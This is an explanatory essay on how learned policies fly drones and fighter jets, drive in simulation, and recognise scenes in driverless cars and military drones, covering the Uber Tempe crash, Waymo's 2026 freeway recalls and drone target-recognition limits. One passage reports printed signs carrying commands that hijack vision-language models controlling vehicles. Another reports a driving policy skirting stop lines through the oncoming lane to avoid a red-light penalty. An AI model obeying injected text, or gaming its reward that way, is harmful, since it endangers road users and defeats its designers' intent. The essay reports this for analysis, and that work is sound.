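The simulator gave the programs the position, velocity, orientation and health of both aircraft without any sensor noise, while the pilot had to follow his opponent through a headset. Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the program's aiming "superhuman" but warned that nobody has such perfect information in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020). The contest also had no missiles, and the only other aircraft was the enemy, so the programs did not have to decide whom to attack.

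Even with this information, the official score was hard to learn from. An untrained program might never point its aircraft's nose within two degrees of the target, and so never receive a reward. Pope and colleagues therefore used expert knowledge to design extra rewards for intermediate steps. They trained several policies for different parts of a fight and another policy to switch between them. Their program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0. Two separately built programs each won every fight against a human pilot, so the wins were probably not luck, but both programs had the same perfect view.

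DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so software can control it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that learned policies first flew it in December 2022. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the team started with defensive manoeuvres to establish that the flights were safe.

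Over those 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That total doesn't separate corrections to the learned policies from changes to the software around them, but it suggests that moving from simulator to jet took much more human work than it did for Swift, which used 50 seconds of flight data. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers need live flights to check how far the simulator differs from the real aircraft. It also says the jet's safety system, which guards against dangerous behaviour, let them revise a policy and fly it again within hours.

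Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between policies. Defense News (2024) reports that the pilots never had to take over, and that officials declined to say how often the jet beat the human-flown F-16. The programme manager said the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents". The flights are therefore good evidence that learned policies can control a full-size fighter close to another aircraft, but they provide almost no public evidence about how well those policies perform in air combat.

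Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while it responded to a simulated threat. A safety pilot is always aboard, according to FlightGlobal. The Air Force Research Laboratory also plans to use the jet to evaluate models of uncrewed aircraft, but the X-62A's record cannot show how such aircraft would perform without a safety pilot.

### Gigaflow's simulated traffic

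A driver in traffic has to deal with many people at once and usually wants to cooperate with them. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy without recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, developed at Apple, puts up to 150 road users on a city map and gives each of them places to reach. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

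One network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. It receives the size, position and velocity of nearby road users as numbers, along with the lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights. The simulator adds some noise and hides some objects, and the network never receives the other road users' destinations. The reward favours reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalises running red lights or stop signs and accelerating too hard.

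Gigaflow gives each driver a random set of reward weights that the others cannot see, so that the policy does not learn to rely on copies of itself driving considerately. Some drivers are cautious, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic, and the policy has to learn to cope with all of them.

The simulated drivers learned to merge without being programmed to. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, the drivers leave their lanes and crash, but after 100 billion steps, they all get through reliably.

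Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy, without further training, on three outside benchmarks. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with scripted hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax recreate 8 to 14 seconds of recorded traffic. The policy beat the best previous system on each, including systems designed specifically for that benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers attribute only five of these to the policy and most of the rest to erratic simulated drivers or to scenarios that began with a collision. They made this assessment themselves, but they published videos of the failures.

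In a longer test, the simulated cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about one police-recorded crash per 829,000 kilometres. The comparison favours the policy because every other simulated driver was a copy of it, set to put safety first, and the researchers had also reduced the random disturbances. The result mainly shows that careful copies of Gigaflow rarely have incidents when they drive among themselves.

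### When the other drivers change

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that a simple program that follows its lane and checks for collisions can score well on the nuPlan benchmark. Beating earlier systems on nuPlan is therefore weak evidence that a system deals well with other drivers.

Distelzweig and colleagues selected 1,000 harder situations from real traffic recordings and tested their own self-play policy against several kinds of simulated driver. The policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among drivers trained by self-play and 48.5 among drivers that imitated recorded human behaviour. Part of the drop may be because the human-like traffic is harder to drive in. One simple rule-based planner also did worse there, although another did slightly better. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies trained with standard rewards become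 too specialised to the drivers they trained with. They did not test Gigaflow's policy, whose random reward weights may reduce the problem.

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for real streets in Tartu, Estonia. Their policies scored about 30 on CARLA's main test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth of the size and were trained far less, so the low score is weak evidence of what self-play can achieve at full scale.

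In 63 tests, one simulated car approached a junction on the main road while another approached on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the rules. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one test. The policy had learned to avoid collisions without relying on the give-way rule, because the reward did not include it. A human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

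The policy also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians who were waiting at a crossing. At some red lights it drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA counts violations differently from the simulator used for training. Sisask and colleagues note that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations with what seems to be a similar penalty, so more training may stop the policy from driving round the line even if the penalty stays the same.

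### Adding a camera

The Gigaflow policy receives a ready-made description of the scene, which a real car would have to produce from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say engineers would have to model perception much more closely before using such a policy in a working car.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) have started to do this in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They first trained a teacher policy by self-play on exact data. A second policy, the student, then drove through the same kind of simulated traffic but saw only simple pictures in which vehicles and pedestrians were boxes. The student learned to copy what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reached. Finally, the researchers adapted the part of the network that interprets images to real camera data and left the part that plans the path unchanged.

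On HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator, the resulting policy had the best overall score of the systems that Rowe and colleagues compared. But it completed only about half of the average route, and on the hardest routes it did worse than a similar network trained on human driving. These results support their claim that driving skill learned among boxes can transfer to realistic images. They also show how much harder driving is when a policy has to interpret the scene as well as choose a path.

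### What carries over to roads and battlefields

The races show that learned controllers can fly small drones fast enough to beat champions on a mapped course. Two teams did this with real drones, using different methods to make skills learned in simulation work in real flight. The X-62A tests make it likely that similar methods can work on much larger aircraft. A drone could use this skill in its last seconds of flight, provided that it has the right target.

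Gigaflow is partial evidence that interaction with others can also be learned, but its results come from simulation and depend on who the other drivers are. Self-play can teach drivers to avoid collisions without teaching them the conventions that people rely on. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, therefore combine self-play with a small amount of human driving data. Sisask and colleagues suggest the same approach for yielding, because they have found no general rule that a simulator could use to determine whether a car has yielded properly.

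None of this work solves the problem of interpreting an unfamiliar scene. A racing drone looks for one kind of object, whose shape and position it already knows, and the dogfighting programs and Gigaflow receive information about objects directly as data.

The designers also set the goals in advance: the drone had to reach the next gate, and the jet had to point its nose at the only other aircraft. If a road worker waves a taxi past a stop sign, the taxi has to recognise that the usual rule no longer applies, and a fixed penalty for crossing the line would discourage it from going. If a military drone reaches the right vehicle and finds soldiers around it with their hands up, better flying would help it hit them but would not help it recognise that it should call off the attack.

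## How a driverless car recognises a scene

A driverless car has to find everything that matters on a street, including things its designers never listed, whereas a racing drone looks for gates. The car's software picks out objects in the sensor data, labels them, tracks them over time and works out what they mean together. In the best-documented failures, the software misinterpreted what the sensors had detected.

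### What each sensor measures

Of the three main sensors, only the camera can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. But it does not measure distance directly. Software can estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras mounted side by side, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. The error in the estimate is roughly

Z² · e / (f · b)

Here Z is the distance to the object, b is the gap between the cameras, f is the focal length in pixels and e is the error, also in pixels, in matching the two images. If f is 2,000, b is 0.3 metres and e is a quarter of a pixel, the error in the estimated distance is about 17 centimetres for an object 20 metres away and more than 4 metres for one 100 metres away. Neural networks can also estimate distance from a single image, using cues such as how large a car usually looks, but these cues are less reliable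 for unfamiliar objects.

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. Light takes about 667 billionths of a second to reach an object 100 metres away and come back, and a good unit can measure that distance to within a few centimetres. These measurements form a cloud of points showing the shape and position of nearby surfaces. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but fog and spray scatter the pulses, and it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

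Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and rain much better. It also uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Its picture is coarse, so a stopped car can be hard to tell from a metal sign beside the road.

### Driving without lidar

Waymo uses all three sensors, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued for years that cars don't need lidar because people drive with their eyes. Road signs, brake lights and lane markings are all meant to be seen, so every driverless car needs cameras. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, which gives Tesla driving examples from millions of drivers. When two kinds of sensor give conflicting readings, the software has to select which to use, and it may select the wrong one.

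The main argument for lidar is that it fails for different reasons from a camera. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss only one pedestrian in a million. In practice, heavy rain or a strange-looking object can make both fail at once. If such shared causes make both miss one pedestrian in 20,000, the pair will miss at least that many, which is still far fewer than either sensor would miss alone.

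High cost used to be a major drawback of lidar. An early roof-mounted unit cost about $75,000, but mass-produced ones now sell for a few hundred dollars. Poor visibility is still a problem for cameras. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Level 2 system after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Each car had a human driver who was supposed to be watching, so the crashes provide little direct evidence about driverless cars, but a second kind of sensor might have helped in those conditions.

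The case for keeping lidar looks stronger for finding objects and measuring their distance, but it is much weaker for understanding a scene. Much of human driving depends on knowing what objects are for. Musk's comparison with people leaves this out, and lidar doesn't supply that knowledge either.

### From detections to tracks

A detection network typically draws a box around each object it finds and gives each possible label a score. Engineers set a threshold, the score a label must reach before the car acts on it. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians. With a low threshold, the detector finds 990 of them and raises 500 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is 99%, but its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is only 66%. With a high threshold, it might find 950 and raise ten false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 99%. Missing a pedestrian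 can be fatal, but a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind.

A single detection gives a position. To get a speed and direction, the software has to link detections over time into a track. It predicts where an object should be by now, finds the new detection that fits best, and corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more trustworthy. If the software expects a pedestrian to be 3.0 metres to the left of the car's path, the lidar measures 2.6 metres and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 2.8 metres. Similar corrections give her speed towards the path. These corrections depend on the software recognising that the new and old detections are of the same person.

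### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a test car run by Uber hit and killed her. The car had a lidar unit, eight radars and a set of cameras, none of which reported a fault. The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, reconstructs how the car's interpretation of her changed.

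| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
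| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The radar estimated Herzberg's speed at once. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history. Each time the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It assumed that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would move along that lane. Even when a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software still expected her to travel along the road.

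Her positions showed that she was crossing the road. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second covers 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, in two and a half seconds. Software that had kept her earlier positions could have used them to predict that she would enter the car's path, without knowing whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else.

The NTSB found that the software's design made no allowance for jaywalking, which people often blame for the crash. This is only part of the explanation. According to the investigators, the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed as long as it kept labelling her as a pedestrian, but it never gave Herzberg that label.

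The late recognition left the car too little time to stop within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking. Uber had capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would just about have been early enough, but the software recognised an emergency only at 1.2 seconds. It then delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard, because Uber was worried about false alarms.

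The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the test operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The board also criticised Uber for managing the known limits of its software badly. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

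Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new version, and reported that the software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Keeping the earlier positions was clearly the right repair. But the replay is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian, because Uber ran the test itself on a crash it had already studied, and the new version included other changes.

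### Stickers on stop signs

Memory also affects how easily someone can fool a car on purpose. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A person would probably have taken the stickers for graffiti, but the researchers had designed the pattern to make a neural network read the sign as a speed limit. The network did so in every image taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

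The researchers had full access to the network they attacked, which only labelled pictures of signs and did not drive a car. In 2025 Ningfei Wang, of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues tried published attacks of this kind on the sign recognition in cars that people can buy. Some attacks worked every time against one function in one car model, but they rarely worked on other models, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier work had suggested.

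One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to fool the system in every frame. If the stickers work in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, they hide the sign for 30 frames in a row only about 4% of the time. In practice the frames are not independent. An attack that works at one distance usually works a metre closer too, so the true figure would be higher.

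The same memory can help an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one brief success may be enough. Stored maps give driverless taxis a further defence because they already show most permanent signs, but they can't confirm temporary ones. Stickers therefore look like a real weakness of individual networks but a modest danger to whole cars, and ordinary roadworks have caused Waymo much more trouble.

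### Cones and closed lanes

A traffic cone is easy to detect and avoid. On a fast road, work crews space cones far enough apart for a car to drive between them. A driver knows that the row of cones closes the lane behind it, but software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle may classify that lane as free space.

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points to another difficulty, the cars' reliance on detailed maps prepared in advance. When roadworks make a map wrong overnight, the software has to decide whether to trust the stored lanes or to trust hand signals and whatever cones and barriers are there, which someone may have knocked over or moved.

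Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, and the first reported trouble with roadworks came five months later. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

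On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one incident that month, told CBS News that his car sped up past construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it. Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day and in June recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

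Waymo told NHTSA that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognised the roadworks, or both. These are different faults. Suppose the car sees a hazard ahead, and the software gives staying in its lane a penalty of 10 and entering a closed lane a penalty of 40, multiplied by the probability that the lane is closed. If it estimates that probability at 20%, the penalty for moving over is 8, and the car drives between the cones because it has failed to recognise the closure. If it estimates the probability at 90% but the designers set the penalty for entering a closed lane at only 10, the penalty for moving over is 9, and the car still moves over. Better recognition would fix only the first case. Waymo has not published how its software weighs such choices, or how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

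Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow down when the car might be inside one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. All of its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

Accounts differ on when Waymo returned to the freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says it started in Phoenix on 29 July. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

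### The November incidents

The repair did not fix the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. A Waymo car drove past the stopped vehicles and tried to get round the patrol cars. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block it with their cars, and that the highway patrol had no contact with the company during the incident.

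The software may have misinterpreted the traffic break in much the same way as it did the cones. Patrol cars moving slowly across several lanes look like ordinary slow vehicles with free road beyond them, and overtaking slow vehicles is normally correct. To interpret the scene correctly, the software has to recognise that the officers are driving that way to keep everyone behind them. Waymo hasn't explained how its car interpreted the patrol cars.

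California's freeway ban followed on 11 November. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles linked the order to both November incidents and to similar ones on 18 May (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The order has no end date. The department told CBS News that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections. It wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it considers lifting the ban. Waymo suspended its driverless freeway rides elsewhere the same day, but it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

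The full count of entries into closed lanes came out when Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, covering about 4,500 cars. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Infobae reports that the last three happened three days after Waymo had narrowed the conditions for freeway driving to keep its cars away from closures. Waymo says none of the 11 entries caused a crash or an injury, but road crews were working in some of the closures with only cones to protect them.

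Waymo has no new software fix yet, so the suspension is its only remedy for now. The June update may have reduced the number of such mistakes per mile, but outsiders cannot tell because the company has not published how often its cars met closures before and after it. The update clearly did not make the cars recognise closures reliably.

### A hidden officer and a flooded road

A second recall, filed on 19 November, describes a collision in Tempe. On 8 May an officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer. AutoSpies reports that the junction looked clear and the car moved forward, colliding with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions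 before losing sight of the officer.

A human driver would remember the instruction and wait. The software may have dropped the instruction once the officer disappeared, or kept it but given it too little weight; Waymo has not said which. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records a similar earlier mistake, in which Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but set off again before the buses had finished signalling. In both cases, the car had to know how long the signal applied as well as recognise it.

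A driverless car can detect a flood and still drive into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but depth is hard to judge because the surface looks much the same at ten centimetres deep as at a metre. As an interim fix, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather where such floods were likely. In May the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

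### Rare scenes in a large fleet

Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles. If a kind of scene occurs once in a million miles, that person has about an even chance of ever seeing it. A fleet that drives four million miles a week encounters it about four times a week, or 200 times a year. If the fleet's software misreads one such scene in twenty, it makes about ten mistakes a year, any of which may be recorded on video.

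The fleet's cars also run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistake. Five cars passed the closure signs in Phoenix on one day, and seven drove between cones in the Bay Area on another. Human drivers misread roadworks too, but seven of them would be unlikely to do it in the same way on the same day. The advantage of shared software is that one good repair reaches every car within days or weeks.

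However, engineers can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the old software got one in ten of these scenes wrong, or about 0.4 a week. Even if the update changed nothing, there would be a 20% chance of a month without a mistake. Engineers can replay old cases and build variations in simulation, but the next closure may have different cones, a different hazard beside it or a patrol car in the way.

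### Vision-language models as a remedy

People can handle unfamiliar scenes because they know what cones, police officers and floods mean. Vision-language models provide some of that knowledge. Waymo already had one for unusual scenes before the freeway incidents of 2026, so those incidents are a reason not to expect too much of these models. But Waymo has not disclosed whether the model was running in those cars or how it interpreted the cones, so the incidents support only limited conclusions.

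In 2025 Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested twelve of these models with about 20,000 questions on driving scenes. When the researchers degraded or removed the pictures, the models often still gave plausible answers, drawing on general knowledge and hints in the question. For example, if someone asks what a car should do about the pedestrian ahead, "slow down" is a good answer even from a model that has no picture of the road. A high score on such questions is therefore poor evidence that a model has interpreted the picture correctly.

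Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2025 Nvidia, which makes much of the hardware for driverless cars, presented a model called Alpamayo-R1 that writes a short explanation of the scene before it plans a path. In a test car it responded in 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels just under 3 metres. Nvidia reports that in its own tests on difficult cases, the model's planned paths were up to 12% more accurate than those of a similar model that did not write explanations. However, an average over difficult cases may include complete failures on a few of them.

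A model that can read signs can also follow text it should ignore. Luis Burbano and colleagues reported in 2025 that printed signs with carefully chosen commands could change the decisions of vision-language models that control vehicles. The attack worked in about four-fifths of tests on one driving model. A written command may work on several models because they all read English, whereas Eykholt's stickers needed a pattern computed for a particular network.

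The safest way to use such a model is probably to let it make the car more cautious but not overrule a decision to stop. It could then have flagged the closed lanes on Route 101, and a sign designed to mislead it could at worst make the car stop or turn away needlessly. Needless stops can still be dangerous on a fast road. If the model raised one false alarm every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would brake or pull over without reason 400 times a week, sometimes in front of a lorry.

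## How a military drone recognises a target

A false alarm is more dangerous on an armed drone than in a driverless taxi, because it can send a warhead towards a farm lorry rather than just make the taxi brake unnecessarily. The drone also has far fewer sensors and less computing power than the taxi, often just a single cheap camera and a small computer, and the soldiers it is looking for are trying to hide.

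### Finding, labelling and following

In early 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The report divides recognition into detecting, classifying and tracking objects, much as in a driverless car. It draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers in Ukraine and the United States.

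A single small neural network often both detects and classifies objects. Its designers fix the list of labels before training. For one Ukrainian product, CSIS reports that the list includes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks. If the list has no label for a combine harvester, the network will either ignore the harvester or label it as the listed object it most resembles.

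A drone can track an object without classifying it. A simple tracker stores a patch of the image, looks for the best match in the next frame, and updates the patch as the target grows and turns. If smoke or a tree hides the target, the best match may be something next to it, and after one update from that match the tracker follows the wrong object. The Lancet drone that switched from an armoured vehicle to a pile of debris may have failed this way.

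In a demonstration that CSIS describes, the pilot found a moving lorry in a magnified part of the video and flipped a switch. The software then drew a red square around the lorry and took over the flying. Many drones that news reports call "AI-guided" also leave the hard part of recognition to the pilot, so their successes are evidence of good tracking but not necessarily of good recognition.

Ukrainian companies mostly train small networks on small sets of pictures, because such networks run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. The drawback is that smaller sets usually include fewer backgrounds, viewing angles and kinds of weather.

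### What distance does to the picture

The width of an object in a camera image, in pixels, is roughly

f · W / Z

Here W is the object's real width, Z is its distance and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the camera has a side view of a vehicle 6 metres long and 2.5 metres high.

| Distance | Size in the image | Total pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 3 × 1.25 | about 4 |
| 1,000 m | 6 × 2.5 | 15 |
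| 500 m | 12 × 5 | 60 |
| 100 m | 60 × 25 | 1,500 |

A drone might detect something on the road from four pixels, but it can't tell from them whether the object is a tank or a tractor. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, says that detection quickly becomes unreliable once the target is only a few pixels across. A longer lens puts more pixels on the vehicle but covers a narrower strip of ground, so the drone is more likely to miss the vehicle altogether.

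Limited computing power makes this worse. Large images take longer to process, so developers may shrink them first. Halving the width and height removes three quarters of the pixels, which harms recognition about as much as doubling the distance to the target. If developers keep the images at full size and each takes a fifth of a second to process, a drone flying at 25 metres a second travels five metres between results. A faster computer adds weight and uses more power, which reduces the drone's range or leaves less capacity for sensors or payload.

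Recognition depends on the viewing angle because a tank has a different outline from the side, the front and above. Fog and rain reduce contrast, and snow makes the background look different from the one the network was trained on. Thermal cameras help at night, but good ones are expensive, and a vehicle whose engine has been off for hours stands out less in thermal images.

### Reported ranges and the September 2026 test

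According to CSIS, recognition range grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. But in May 2025 the Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that FPV cameras could not achieve a range of 500 metres. Both may be right, because the figures probably refer to different cameras and targets, and "recognise" can mean anything from noticing a vehicle to identifying the type of tank. CSIS also relied heavily on information from companies that sell these systems.

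A longer lock-on range matters because jamming can cut the link between the drone and its operator. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment out to about 200 or 300 metres. Janes, the defence publisher, quotes a Ukrainian deputy minister as saying that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jamming tends to operate. A drone that can lock on only at 300 metres may lose contact with its operator before the operator has chosen a target.

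In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested guidance systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

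This was a more demanding test than a company's own demonstration, because everyone faced the same task. But three attempts are few. If a drone hits with probability p each time, independently, its chance of at least two hits in three is

3p² − 2p³

A system that hits 60% of the time would pass about 65% of the time, and one that hits 80% of the time would pass about 90% of the time. The published conditions don't mention civilian traffic, decoys, camouflage, jamming or bad weather. They also don't specify how much the pilot helped to find the vehicle before handing over control. The result is good evidence that several products can follow a moving vehicle from 500 metres, but very weak evidence that they could pick the right vehicle out of a queue.

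An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI assistance regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. The software missed many Russian tanks, even though its developers had plenty of footage of them to train on. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty and will soon match the best pilots. Hipp has a product to promote, and his figure is the network's confidence score, which may differ from how often the network is right.

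### The Air Force's 25%

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had been trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile, and it performed well under those conditions. When the data came from a new viewing angle, it was right only about 25% of the time.

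The 90% was the program's own confidence, though people often retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Simpson said the program "was confidently wrong" (Fudzilla, 2021), and he blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. If a recogniser's scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 90% are correct. Here about 25 were, so requiring a score of at least 80% would have stopped few of these errors.

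According to Fudzilla, armed forces find this hard to fix because they may have a huge archive of overhead images but almost none from other angles, which nobody needed before. Researchers on driverless cars, by contrast, can go out and collect more examples.

The experiment is almost five years old, and the public account is one general's summary. The 25% came from a test, although Military Times described it in 2026 as accuracy "in real conditions", which sounds like a combat result. Recognisers have improved since the experiment, but newer published figures for military systems under a changed viewing angle are hard to find. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a related civilian example, in which researchers at Binghamton University look for landmines in aerial images. Their results suggest that out-of-sample tests,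 which use images from outside the training data, are important. Without such a test, developers may not learn that a recogniser depends on one kind of terrain or camera angle until somebody uses it under different conditions.

### When most vehicles are civilian

A recogniser that scores well in tests can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 10 are military. If the recogniser finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag 9 military vehicles and about 20 others.

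| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Civilian | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| All vehicles | about 29 | about 971 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 29 alarms are right, a precision of 31%. The detector rarely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, but civilian vehicles outnumber military ones 99 to 1. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same detector would raise 450 correct alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 98%.

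So a precision figure from the front line, where almost everything that moves belongs to an army, does not apply to a road far behind it. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that in 2026 Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on Russian lorries up to 200 kilometres from the front, on roads that civilians also use. For nine in ten alarms to be correct on the road in the table, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 20 to one. Checking more video frames is of limited help, because a van that looks military in one frame will probably look military in the next.

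The same detector can still be very useful to a person. It narrows 1,000 vehicles to 29, and an operator who checks each one carefully can reject most of the 20 mistakes. The US Army calls its work on small drones "aided" target recognition (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*). The American-made Hornet drones that Ukraine flies reportedly work similarly, with software that may flag an object and an operator who selects it before the drone attacks. If drones attacked every vehicle the detector flagged, without an operator's review, they would attack about 20 civilian vehicles along with nine military ones.

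### What a picture leaves out

These calculations assume that a camera can detect whether a target is military, which it often can't. Under the laws of war, soldiers may not attack civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, anyone who is surrendering, or anyone who is out of action because of wounds and has stopped fighting. These rules depend on what people are doing and intend to do, but a recogniser can only use their appearance.

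A pickup truck looks the same whether a farmer or a squad of infantry is using it. A man lying still in a field may be dead, wounded, asleep or waiting to shoot. Developers could train a network to recognise raised arms, which would catch some clear cases of surrender but miss a soldier too badly hurt to lift his arms. Distance also makes recognition harder. With the camera in the earlier example, a person 1.8 metres tall is less than four pixels high at 500 metres and 18 pixels high at 100 metres. At 25 metres a second, the drone covers the last 100 metres in four seconds. There appears to be no public test of how well any drone recognises surrender or wounds.

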